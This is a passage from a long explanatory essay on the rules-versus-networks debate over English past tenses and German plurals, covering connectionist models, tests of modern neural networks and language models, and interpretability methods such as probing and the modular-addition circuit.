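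The islands also change what we can conclude from "ploamph". It is strange as a whole, but it ends in an "f" sound. Several of the other strangest verbs, including "smairf", also end in "f" or in the similar "th" of "smeelth". On Albright and Hayes's measure, these verbs belong to the most dependable neighbourhood in English. Prasada and Pinker measured resemblance mainly by rhyme and by rare combinations of sounds, which may be the wrong measure for the regular ending.

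Albright and Hayes also tested a purely analogical model. It sometimes favoured an implausible past tense because of one very similar verb, and it could not find patterns that depend on an abstract description of sounds. This result counts against their model, but Eddington succeeded with other analogical models on different data, so it is too early to judge analogical models in general.

The weaker version of Pinker's theory can accommodate the islands, since stored regular verbs could support "-ed" on similar verbs. But if memory can produce these forms, a speaker's success with "rick" or "plip" is no longer evidence for the rule, and the argument has to rest on verbs that memory cannot help with.

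Albright and Hayes's program also shows that a system can contain a general rule without using it for most of its answers, a distinction the debate often missed. Its stated rule for "-ed" covers every regular verb, but a narrower rule usually has a higher score and produces the answer instead. Removing the rule for hissing sounds, for example, would change the score of "rushed" but not that of "hugged". A realised rule for "-ed" would require a single mechanism at work in every case, which the program therefore lacks.

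### A default that covers few words

Most English verbs are regular, so a network could favour "-ed" for unfamiliar verbs simply because "-ed" was more common in its training data. This makes it hard to tell from English whether an ending is a default or just the most common one. Pinker and his colleagues therefore looked for a language in which the default ending is rare.

German has several ways of forming plurals, including the endings "-e", "-er" and "-en", and only a small fraction of nouns take "-s". In *German Inflection: The Exception That Proves the Rule* (1995), Gary Marcus and colleagues argued that "-s" is nevertheless the default. The ordinary plural of "Mann" (man) is "Männer", but a family called Mann are "die Manns". Marcus and colleagues listed 21 circumstances in which speakers should have no plural to retrieve from memory, such as when the noun is a name, a foreign word,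 an abbreviation or unlike any German noun, and argued that speakers use "-s" in all of them. They also asked German speakers to rate plurals of invented nouns presented as ordinary words, foreign words or names. If speakers use a rare ending in so many unrelated circumstances, its frequency cannot explain why they use it so widely.

McClelland and Patterson report that two patterns that had seemed similar to the German plural, the German past participle in "-t" and a class of Arabic plurals, turned out on a closer count not to be in the minority. The argument then rested on the German plural.

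Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa tested it in 2000 by asking German adults for plurals in several of the listed circumstances. If one default rule takes over whenever memory fails, "-s" should be about equally common in all of them. It was nearly universal only for surnames. With first names, two girls called Ulrike could be "Ulriken". Marcus and colleagues' own ratings had already differed between foreign words and names. Hahn and Nakisa also found that adding an "-s" rule to several memory-based models of the whole plural system did not improve the fit.

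A defender of the default can reply that memory hadn't failed for "Ulrike", because many German nouns that end in "-e" form their plural with "-n". That is plausible, but it weakens the original argument. The list of 21 circumstances was supposed to identify in advance the cases where memory has nothing to contribute. If we assume that memory was involved whenever speakers choose another ending, no pattern of plurals could count against the rule.

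Even a default that really applied to only a minority of words would not have ruled out networks. Mary Hare, Jeffrey Elman and Kim Daugherty argued in *Default Generalisation in Connectionist Networks* (1995) that needing a majority was a limitation of two-layer networks like the original one. Their simulations showed that networks with hidden units can learn a default without a majority.

A toy example shows why a hidden layer matters. Suppose a single number from 0 to 10 describes how each verb sounds, and verbs between 4 and 6 are irregular while all others are regular. A network that connects this number directly to an output unit for "regular" can only divide the range at one point, so it can't give the same answer for 2 and 8 and a different one for 5. Two hidden units solve this. Unit A turns on above 4, unit B turns on above 6, and the output unit turns on if 0.5 − A + B is greater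 than zero. For 2, both hidden units are off and the sum is 0.5, so the verb is regular. For 5, only A is on and the sum is −0.5, so the verb is irregular. For 8, both are on and the sum is 0.5 again. The sum would also be 0.5 for a verb at 1,000, far outside the training range.

This network treats "regular" as the default, whatever share of its training verbs is regular. It arguably implements a default rule, since the same constant of 0.5 makes every regular verb regular and only the signature of an exception overrides it. But the solution works because the exceptions cluster in one region. German nouns with non-default plural endings make up most of the ordinary vocabulary and don't fall into a few clusters, so the argument shows that a network can have a default, but not that it would learn the German one. Researchers later trained much larger networks on German plurals.

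### Why batters "flied out"

In baseball, a batter "flies out" when a fielder catches a ball he has hit high into the air. Most people say that he "flied out" rather than "flew out". The verb comes from the noun "fly", meaning a ball hit in that way, and nouns have no past tense. On Pinker's theory, a verb made from a noun therefore can't inherit "flew", even though it sounds exactly like the ordinary verb "fly", so the regular rule supplies "flied". Pinker and Prince had mentioned such verbs as a problem for a network that receives only sounds.

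Kim, Pinker and colleagues tested the explanation in 1991 by asking people to judge regular and irregular past tenses of new verbs. Their judgements depended partly on whether the verb came from a noun. Adults without a college education showed the same effect in a second experiment, so lessons in correct grammar are unlikely to be the cause. A third experiment tested the linguist George Lakoff's proposal that the irregular form goes with a word's more central meaning and the regular form with its more marginal meaning. The ratings did not support this proposal.

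Michael Ramscar challenged the result in 2002 with the invented verb "frink". People preferred "frank" to "frinked" when they saw the verb without a meaning or in a context that suggested something like drinking, but they preferred "frinked" when the context suggested something like blinking. Whether they thought the verb came from a noun made no difference. McClelland and Patterson took this to show that meaning influences the use of the regular ending, even though the rule is supposed to ignore meaning.

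Ramscar's results show that speakers draw on meaning, but not where it acts. A meaning like that of "blink" might make "frinked" more attractive, as it would in a single network. Or it might make "drank" less likely to come to mind, so that speakers fall back on a rule that ignores meaning. Either way, a network that receives only sounds can't fully explain how speakers form the past tense. Researchers still disagree about whether it also needs a record of how a word was built or a representation of what the word means.

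### How often children say "goed"

In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Marcus and colleagues measured how often children make errors such as "goed" and "comed", which mark the second of the three stages Rumelhart and McClelland had set out to reproduce. They examined 11,521 irregular past tenses in the recorded speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5 per cent, and errors continued at a low rate from age two into the school years.

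For most children, the dip in the U-shaped curve is small. A typical child goes from nearly always saying "came" to saying it about 97 times in 100, and keeps making occasional errors for years. The 1986 network, by contrast, favoured regularised forms over the correct ones for about twenty passes through its vocabulary. Its designers had counted the U shape as a success, but most children hardly go through such a stage.

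Marcus and colleagues explained the errors as failures of memory. A child who knows "came" usually retrieves it, and retrieving it blocks the rule. When retrieval fails, which happens more often with verbs the child has heard less, the child applies the rule and says "comed". On this account, the child's grammar has no fault to correct. *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014) reports that the study also found the onset of these errors to be unrelated to changes in how caregivers spoke.

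However, a low average error rate can hide much higher rates for particular verbs, periods or children. Suppose that in one recording a child uses common irregular verbs such as "went" 90 times without an error, and ten rarer ones once each, getting five wrong. The overall error rate is 5 per cent, but the rate for the rarer verbs is 50 per cent. An average over several years can also hide a few months of frequent errors. A boy called Abe, whose speech his parents recorded in detail, regularised about 24 per cent of his irregular past tenses, many times the typical rate. For such a child, or for such verbs, "comed" looks more like a form the child accepts for a time than a slip.

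Marcus and colleagues also claimed that the first error marks the moment when a child acquires the rule. In Adam's recordings, it fell within three months in which his use of "-ed", where the sentence required it, rose from 0 to 100 per cent. James Hoeffner re-examined the recordings in his 1996 doctoral thesis, and McClelland and Patterson rely heavily on his findings. The 100 per cent figure is based on eight verbs, and it is equally accurate to say that Adam's first error came during six months in which his use of "-ed" rose from 24 to 44 per cent. All three children Hoeffner studied took about a year to go from rarely using the ending to using it fairly reliably, and the date of a child's first error did not help to predict the course of the rise.

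This is good evidence against sudden mastery, which Pinker had described as a "Eureka" moment, but weaker evidence against a rule. A child might suddenly grasp that "-ed" goes on any verb and then need a year to apply it reliably in fast speech. The rates and the timing therefore count against particular accounts on both sides, the network's deep U and the rule's sudden arrival, but don't favour either kind of mechanism.

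McClelland and Patterson also cite a 1995 report by Yasuhiro Shirai and Roger Andersen that young children first use the past tense mostly for brief, completed events with a result, as in "I dropped it", and only gradually extend it to others. But this concerns when children use the past tense. When they do use it, they might still add the ending to every verb in the same way.

### Losing one kind of verb

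If a rule produces regular past tenses and memory produces irregular ones, then brain damage should sometimes impair one and spare the other. Michael Ullman and colleagues reported in 1997 that it does. One of their patients had damage towards the front left of the brain and spoke haltingly, with few word endings. He gave the correct past tense for 69 per cent of irregular verbs but for only 20 per cent of regular ones and 5 per cent of invented ones. People with Parkinson's disease also tended to do worse on regular verbs, while people with Alzheimer's disease who had trouble finding words showed the opposite pattern. Ullman and colleagues proposed that memory for words depends on the brain systems that store facts, and that grammatical rules depend on the systems that control practised skills.

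Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg replied in 1999 with a single network in which damage could also impair one kind of verb more than another. The network had units for the sounds of the present and past tense and, between them, a meaning unit for each verb it had been trained on. All verbs used the same connections. Damaging the meaning units impaired irregular verbs most, because the network tended to treat every verb as regular and relied on the meaning unit for "take" to produce "took". Damaging the sound units impaired invented verbs most, because those verbs had no meaning units to compensate.

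So separate losses do not require one part for a rule and another for exceptions. But the "single network" is less uniform than its name suggests, because it uses two sources of information, sound and meaning, and damage can affect one without the other. Both theories therefore divide the system in two, but they disagree about whether the division is between rule and memory or between sound and meaning.

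The network easily explains patients who lose irregular verbs and patients who have trouble with invented ones. Patients who can say "took" but not "walked" are harder to explain, because the network has a meaning unit for "walk" as well as for "take".

Helen Bird, with McClelland, Patterson and others, looked for another explanation for those patients' results. Regular past tenses are often harder to pronounce, because the ending adds a consonant. In Ullman and colleagues' list, the regular forms ended in an average of 2.0 consonants and the irregular ones in 1.2. Bird and colleagues found ten patients with halting speech who did better on irregular verbs, then retested them with regular and irregular verbs matched for difficulty of pronunciation.

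| Task | Irregular, unmatched list | Regular, unmatched list | Irregular, matched list | Regular, matched list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the past tense | 37 | 20 | 26 | 29 |
| Repeating a past tense | 68 | 47 | 65 | 64 |
| Reading a past tense aloud | 44 | 24 | 41 | 27 |

The figures are percentages correct. The difference between regular and irregular forms vanished in two of the three tasks but survived in reading. Bird and colleagues attributed the reading result to irregular forms such as "ground" and "rose" that are also names of things. That explanation may be right, but they offered it after seeing the result. The first pair of columns also matters because it shows that the patients had more trouble with regular forms even when they only had to repeat them, and repeating "walked" doesn't require a rule for forming it.

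Evidence from two other groups weakened in a similar way. Affected members of the British KE family have a defect in a single gene, and early tests with a few words suggested they had special trouble with regular endings. On a longer, better controlled list, they had equal trouble with regular and irregular verbs. Ullman's patients with Parkinson's disease often distorted invented verbs, saying "pragged" for "plagged", but they put the right ending on 91 per cent of them.

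Under Davies's requirement of a common cause, loss of regular past tenses is evidence for a mechanism that serves all of them only if no other feature the lost forms share, such as a difficult group of final consonants, explains the loss. Bird and colleagues showed that another shared feature largely explained it in their ten patients. Researchers who disable parts of a network can choose where to do the damage, but they also have to rule out such alternative explanations.

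### What each side conceded in 2002

In 2002 the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the two positions together. In *The past and future of the past tense*, Pinker and Ullman (2002) maintained that words and rules are separate systems, but denied that their theory needs a special module for exceptions. Because the two systems overlap in what they can express, either a memorised word or the product of a rule can fill the past-tense slot in a sentence. On their account, an irregular verb arises when learners memorise a complex form whole instead of analysing it into a stem and an ending.

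McClelland and Patterson replied that this leaves out how regular the irregular verbs are. "Kept" has the "t" that a regular verb would have, with a changed vowel. "Had" and "made" drop a consonant and add a regular "d". Of 181 irregular verbs on Pinker and Prince's list, 59 per cent have past tenses ending in "t" or "d", and nearly all the rest keep the consonants of the stem, as "sing/sang" does. Only "be", "go" and two derivatives of "go" share nothing with the regular pattern. In a single network, "keep" can use most of the connections used for "walk" and needs special treatment only for the vowel. On Pinker and Ullman's theory, the system that produces "kept" makes no use of the rule.

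The pattern is real, but it is partly historical. If speakers long ago memorised forms that a rule had built, those forms would still carry traces of the ending, even if no one now uses the regular pattern to produce them. The evidence would favour the single network only if it showed that present-day speakers find "kept" easier because of its regular "t".

The concessions brought the two sides closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Pinker's side had accepted that irregular patterns spread by resemblance, as in a network, and that speakers may store some regular forms too. In a rejoinder, Pinker and Ullman said that the issue was "combination and structure, not gradedness", which gives up any argument that depends on regular forms showing no gradedness. They continued to defend the claim that a speaker treats a verb stem as a unit and joins an ending to it.

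McClelland and Patterson admitted that no complete connectionist model yet existed. Joanisse and Seidenberg's network gave each verb its own meaning unit, so it could not represent similarities in meaning between verbs, which Ramscar's results seemed to require. McClelland and Patterson also granted that a network can closely approximate a categorical rule when the pattern in its training data is fully regular, as with the English ending "-ing".

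McClelland and Patterson's largest concession was that someone could build a rule-based model with every property they had argued for, if its rules had graded strengths, grew stronger with experience, took account of sound and meaning, and worked alongside information about particular words. Albright and Hayes's model already had some of these features. McClelland and Patterson thought such a model might be "empirically indistinguishable from a connectionist account" and might simply describe a network at a higher level. In 2014, Seidenberg and Plaut, both connectionists, wrote that it was not clear who had won the debate. If McClelland and Patterson were right about such models, more ratings of invented verbs could not have settled it, because the two accounts would have differed only in the mechanism that produced the ratings.

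## Modern networks and language models on the same task

By 2018, engineers working on machine translation had developed much better networks for turning one sequence of symbols into another, and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University used one to reopen the past-tense debate. The studies that followed, up to 2022, are now historical because their networks learned only to inflect words. More recent work tests large language models, which pick up inflection while learning to predict text.

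### A network that takes sounds in order

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used an encoder-decoder, a pair of linked networks. The encoder reads a verb one sound at a time. It represents each sound by an embedding, a list of 300 numbers learned in training, and computes a state for each sound that also reflects the surrounding sounds. The decoder then produces the past tense one sound at a time until it produces a stop symbol.

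For each new sound, the decoder takes a weighted average of the encoder's states, with fresh weights every time, a procedure called attention. When it reaches the "k" of "walked", for instance, it can give most of the weight to the "k" of "walk". It then assigns a probability to every possible next sound. The probability of a complete past tense is the product of these steps:

p(past tense | verb) = p(first sound | verb) × p(second sound | verb, first sound) × … × p(stop | verb, all the sounds).

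Several of Pinker and Prince's objections no longer apply to such a network. It takes in sounds in order, so two words made of the same triples of sounds get different codes. It also represents "slit" and "silt" with the same embeddings in a different order. The decoder can produce any string of sounds, so it needs no list of candidates. One network can also learn several inflections if a marker in the input specifies which one to produce.

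Kirov and Cotterell trained a network on 80 per cent of a set of 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept 10 per cent for the final test. The network gave the correct past tense for 98.9 per cent of the unseen regular verbs and 28.6 per cent of the unseen irregular ones. When it got an irregular verb wrong, it always added the regular ending to the stem, as in "throwed", and never produced blends like "ated". Its rare errors on regular verbs were odder, such as "thun" for "thin" and "drooled" for "drawl". A second network, trained on the past tense together with three other verb forms, learned faster than the first, which suggests that it used what the forms have in common.

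The training vocabulary stayed the same throughout, so a sudden influx of regular verbs could not have caused the errors. Accuracy on irregular verbs showed no clear overall dip, but the answers for individual verbs alternated, as when "cling" switched between "clinged" and "clung" several times in the first 40 passes. Most children hardly show an overall dip either, so its absence is not much of a fault.

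Other objections still apply. The network receives only sounds, so it can't distinguish "write" from "right". Kirov and Cotterell thought it could probably learn unnatural patterns, such as reversing a word. It has no built-in features that different sounds share, so training would never adjust its embedding for a sound absent from the training data, like the one at the end of "Bach". Kirov and Cotterell also didn't test it on verbs as strange as "ploamph", which the 1986 network had failed on.

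They set aside the question of whether the network uses rules. In their view, a system only has to behave as if it followed rules to count as rule-governed, so any system that picks up systematic patterns may qualify. They tested whether the network behaves like people by comparing its probabilities with the answers that Albright and Hayes had collected from people for invented verbs such as "rife". They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the network and the people put the verbs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for Albright and Hayes's rule program.

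### The same network, trained again

Those correlations came from a single training run. The 1986 network started with every weight at zero, but modern networks start with random weights, so two runs on the same verbs produce different networks. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 copies of Kirov and Cotterell's network, ten on each of two overlapping sets of verbs. All 20 inflected their training verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, so Kirov and Cotterell's run had evidently been lucky.

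Part of the instability comes from how the network distributes its probabilities. For the invented verb "nold", one copy gave "nolded" a probability of 0.987 and the runner-up, "nelt", 0.012. When the first choice for most verbs scores above 0.98, tiny differences determine how the verbs rank. The copies nearly always agreed on the first choice, usually a regular form, but seldom on the second.

People differ from one another too, so Corkery and colleagues treated each copy of the network as a separate speaker. They trained 50 copies and drew 100 answers per verb from each. The pooled answers correlated with people's at 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The networks also used irregular forms too often. People preferred an irregular form for only one verb, "chind", which they left unchanged. Irregular forms were the networks' most common answers for several verbs, including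 "chound" for "chind". Albright and Hayes's 16-year-old program fitted people better than the networks did on six of eight measures.

Stopping the training early, after ten passes, improved the match with adults on invented verbs, raising the average correlations to 0.47 and 0.50. But the networks got only 6.5 per cent of real irregular verbs right at that stage, so they could resemble adults on invented verbs or real ones, though not both at once.

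### German plurals again

In English the regular ending is also by far the most common, so McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, studied German plurals instead. They asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of the 24 invented nouns that Marcus and colleagues had used in 1995. Twelve rhyme with real nouns, as "Spert" does with "Wert", and the other twelve, such as "Fnöhk", do not. They presented all 24 as neuter, because speakers have no strong favourite ending for neuter nouns of one syllable. They then trained 25 copies of the encoder-decoder on 8,694 real nouns, and the copies got 88.8 per cent of unseen real nouns right. The table shows how often, in per cent, speakers and networks chose each ending for the invented nouns.

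| Ending | Speakers, rhyming nouns | Speakers, other nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 |
| -en or -n | 25.0 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| -er | 17.4 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| -s | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The results count against both sides of the old dispute. If "-s" were the default whenever speakers can't rely on memory, they should have used it for most of the strange nouns, but they used it for only about one in 16. The networks also differed from speakers. As the nouns became stranger, speakers used "-en" more often, while the networks used it less and produced "-e" almost every time. Among the real nouns that rhyme with the invented ones, 73 per cent take "-e", so the networks were applying the most common ending for nouns of that kind. Marcus and colleagues had predicted that a network would favour whatever was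 frequent.

The comparison is a little unfair to the networks. All 25 copies learned from the same list, with one correct plural for each noun, whereas German speakers grow up hearing different plurals in different regions. McCurdy and colleagues mention "Mädels" in the north and "Mädeln" in the south. These regional differences could explain why the speakers varied more, but not why strangeness had opposite effects on speakers and networks.

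### Accuracy and resemblance come apart

These results might have been specific to one network design, so Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022) compared five in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*. Four were recurrent networks, with or without attention, whose encoders read the word in one direction or both. The fifth was a transformer, which relates every sound directly to every other instead of passing information along the word. They trained ten copies of each. The table gives the English results, with correlations between the average probability the copies gave each invented past tense and people's ratings of it.

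| System | Unseen regular verbs correct (per cent) | Correlation, regular forms | Correlation, irregular forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright and Hayes's rule program | 99.7 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Recurrent, both directions, attention | 97.5 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, both directions, no attention | 82.7 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Recurrent, one direction, attention | 96.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Recurrent, one direction, no attention | 77.7 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
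| Transformer | 99.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The transformer was the first of these networks to match people's ratings better than the rule program did. It also had the highest average correlation with ratings of German plurals, although its answers still used "-e" too often. Wiemerslage and colleagues found no relation between a network's accuracy and its resemblance to people across all 35 combinations of network and type of ending in the two languages. For example, Kirov and Cotterell's design (second row of the table) got nearly all the unseen regular verbs right but had the lowest correlation for regular forms, below that of the least accurate network.

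High accuracy on unseen real words therefore did not show how these networks generalise. Most unseen English verbs are regular and resemble many familiar ones, so a general rule, a set of narrow rules and a comparison with similar verbs all give the same answer. In Kirov and Cotterell's test, the rule program scored 94.5 per cent overall by getting every regular verb right and every irregular verb wrong, just as a program that always added the regular ending would. Their network scored 95.1 per cent. Accuracy can still rule out a bad model, as it did the one from 1986, but choosing among good models requires testing them on words for which they give different answers.

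### Making rules and analogies disagree

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues looked for such words among English nouns made from adjectives. Adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. Hofmann and colleagues studied GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, so they could count how often each word appeared in that text.

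They fitted two simpler models to the same text. One was Albright and Hayes's program, which applies the most reliable rule that covers a new adjective. The other was an exemplar model, which uses stored examples instead of rules. It adds up the new adjective's similarity to every stored adjective that takes "-ity", does the same for "-ness", and picks the ending with the larger total. Each model came in two versions, one counting every word once and the other counting every occurrence.

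The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the predictions differ. The rule program chooses "-ity" because it applies a rule that adjectives ending in "-tive" take "-ity". The exemplar model that counts each word once also chooses "-ity", because more of the similar adjectives take it. But one of the most similar is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity". The exemplar model that counts occurrences therefore chooses "-ness", and so does GPT-J.

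Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives of each of the four kinds and tested GPT-J with 12 different prompts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model's choice matched GPT-J's.

| Invented adjectives | Rules, words | Rules, occurrences | Exemplars, words | Exemplars, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
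| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

As expected, the models matched GPT-J about equally well on the regular kinds. On the variable kinds, the exemplar model that counts occurrences matched it best, and Hofmann and colleagues concluded from this that GPT-J does not form all these nouns by rule. The margins are thin for that conclusion. For "-ive", the lead over the better rule model was about one adjective in 50 and was not statistically significant. For "-ous", it was about two in 50. Guessing would match half the time, so even the best model leaves much of GPT-J's behaviour unexplained. The exemplar model that counts each word once came last on both kinds, so the best model's lead depends on counting occurrences as well as on using exemplars.

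GPT-J might still use a rule for the regular kinds and analogy for the rest, much as Pinker proposed for people. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took real nouns for which only one of the two forms occurs in the training text and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that form to the missing one. They reasoned that if a rule builds "selfishness" afresh each time, the word's frequency should make no difference. But for all ten kinds of adjective they examined, GPT-J's preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. The effect was larger where the two endings compete more, as an exemplar model predicts.

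This is good evidence that GPT-J stores even its regular nouns. It counts against a strict theory that speakers never store forms a rule can build, but a system could have a rule and also remember common words. Memory would then matter most where the rule is least reliable, which would produce the same pattern. We should also expect a model trained to predict text to be sensitive to word frequency, whatever mechanism it uses for new words.

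### People use analogy too

A defender of these networks can reply that people also vary and also extend patterns by resemblance, as in Bybee and Moder's "splung". If so, neither variation nor analogy distinguishes a network from a human speaker.

Hofmann and colleagues' own data support the second half of this reply. They asked 22 English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. An exemplar model again best matched the majority's choices, but this time it was the version that counts each word once. It matched 76 per cent of the choices for "-ive" and 64 per cent for "-ous". The corresponding rule model matched 72 and 56 per cent, which is two fewer adjectives for "-ive" and four fewer for "-ous". GPT-J matched 63 and 50 per cent, and the later GPT-4 only 44 and 40, no better than guessing. On this evidence, both people and GPT-J may use analogy, but people are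 influenced by how many different words follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J is influenced by how often particular words occur.

People find a rare word such as "precancellation" more familiar than its frequency would suggest, because they recognise its parts. GPT-J, by contrast, assigned slightly lower probabilities to rare words with recognisable parts than to other rare words. Janet Pierrehumbert, a co-author of the study, told Ravindran (2025) that this failure to build a human-like mental dictionary probably helps explain why language models need so much training text.

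The first half of the reply, that people vary, is weaker because human variation has a pattern. Speakers as a group shift towards certain endings as words become stranger or resemble certain families. In Corkery and colleagues' networks, the second choices differed from run to run only because the random starting weights did.

Even if the whole reply succeeded, it would defend networks only as models of people and wouldn't show that networks have a rule. If neither people nor networks had a realised rule for "-ness", they would be alike in that respect, and Pinker and Prince would have been wrong about people.

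### Invented words in recent models

Tests published since 2025 give different results for different patterns. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested language models and native speakers on 30 invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is. However, the test can't separate rules from analogy. Each invented word was a real word with its first consonant changed, so a model could get the right answer by copying what happens to the real word.

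*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) used a harder test. It compared small transformers trained on Spanish verbs with 107 Spanish speakers who had seen two forms of an invented verb and supplied a third. The last consonant of the verb's stem changed between forms in a way not found in real verbs, for example from "bus-" to "but-". The transformers learned the irregular pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to the invented ones as people did.

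The best recent evidence for something like a rule concerns a simpler pattern, the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word regardless of spelling, as in "a university" and "an hour". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied this choice in small versions of the language models Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Each model has an embedding for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Kim and Lee looked for a single direction among these embeddings, a fixed set of weights that turns an embedding into a score, high for words that begin with a vowel sound and low for the rest. They fitted the weights to words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested them on words whose spelling is misleading. The scores correctly classified all 41 of these words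 in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

They then carried out a version of Berko's test with invented embeddings in place of invented words. For each model they drew 500 random embeddings that resembled those of real words, removed the part of each that lay along the direction, and added back an amount of their choosing:

z(α) = z̃ + αd.

Here z̃ is the embedding without that part, d is the direction and α is the amount. They gave each model a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", with the invented item at the end, and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" in the English translation. They changed only α between versions of the item. All three models favoured "a" on average when α had the value typical of words that begin with a consonant, and favoured "an", though less strongly, when it had the value typical of words that begin with a vowel.

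Memory of particular words cannot explain this, since the models had never seen the items. Analogy could explain it only if the models compared words almost entirely by their first sound, and an analogy that narrow would be hard to distinguish from a rule. But unlike the past tense, this choice has hardly any exceptions, and McClelland and Patterson had already granted that networks can come close to a categorical rule in such cases. Kim and Lee claim only rule-like generalisation and say their experiments were not designed to show whether the models apply a symbolic rule. The test identifies one feature that controls the choice, but a realised rule would also require a single mechanism that responds to that feature in both familiar and invented words.

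## Looking for rules inside trained networks

Kim and Lee's study did not show how a model gets from the sound of a word to "a" or "an". Researchers would need to examine the model's intermediate states to find out whether a single mechanism selects the article.

Researchers could already examine some of the inner workings of trained networks in the early days of connectionism. Rumelhart and McClelland printed the weights of their eight-unit network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such work, mentions that in 1992 Giles and colleagues sorted the hidden states of a recurrent network into groups and described its decisions as steps from one group to another. Researchers can now study far larger networks, and they routinely change the internal states as well as read them. They usually look for a circuit, the set of connected components that produces a particular behaviour.

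### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal states. To test whether a past-tense network represents that a verb ends in "t", the researcher records the activations of its hidden units for many verbs, labels each record with the verb's last sound, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe can also predict the last sound of new verbs, the activations contain that information.

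Even when a probe can detect a property in a network's activations, the network may not use that property. Imagine two hidden units that both turn on for verbs ending in "t", but only the first connects to the output. A probe attached to the second unit will detect the ending every time, although that unit has no effect on the past tenses the network produces. A powerful probe may also compute the property from other information in the activations. Yonatan Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a warning that such a probe may find features "not actually used by the network".

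In an intervention, the researcher changes the network's internal state and measures the effect on the output. Ablation usually sets a component's activation to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces the activation with the one the component had for a different input. In the example, disabling the first unit might change some answers, but disabling the second would change none.

The claim that a network has a realised rule is a claim about what causes its outputs, so even a perfect probe can't establish it, though researchers can use a probe to decide where to intervene. A single successful intervention isn't enough either, because the same component has to be responsible for the output in all the cases the rule covers.

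### Adding numbers on a clock

The clearest example of a rule inside a trained network comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary label, so the input did not show that 5 comes just before 6.

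The trained network placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. An ordinary clock is enough to show how this works. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which gives (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It then combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

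sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The results are 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is the position of 1 o'clock. Finally, the network gives each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of its angle from 1 o'clock. The correct answer, 1 o'clock, gets a score of 1, and its neighbours, 12 and 2, get 0.87.

The neighbours' scores are very close to the correct answer's score of 1, a weakness that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out. On a clock with 113 positions they would be even closer, at 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. Suppose we add a second clock on which each hour takes up 150 degrees. The correct answer scores 1 there too, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two clocks gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours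 and at most 1 for any other answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss, which is near zero when the network gives the correct answer a probability close to 1. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73. Each of the ten directions in the table is a fixed combination of hidden units. Each circle has two directions, which carry the cosine and sine of the sum.

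| What the network kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| In the output scores, only the parts that belong to the five circles | 0.00000007 |
| In the hidden layer, only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| In the hidden layer, everything except the ten directions | 5.27 |

The network did slightly better when it kept only the five circles than when it kept everything, and it did worse than guessing when their ten directions were removed. Removing any one of the circles also raised the loss considerably.

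This network has a realised rule for modular addition by Davies's standard of a common cause. The five circles work together on every sum, including sums outside the training set, and hardly anything else contributes. They play the same part as the four weights that carried out the swap in the rule of 78, although no one designed this task to make the rule easy to find in the weights.

### From stored answers to a rule

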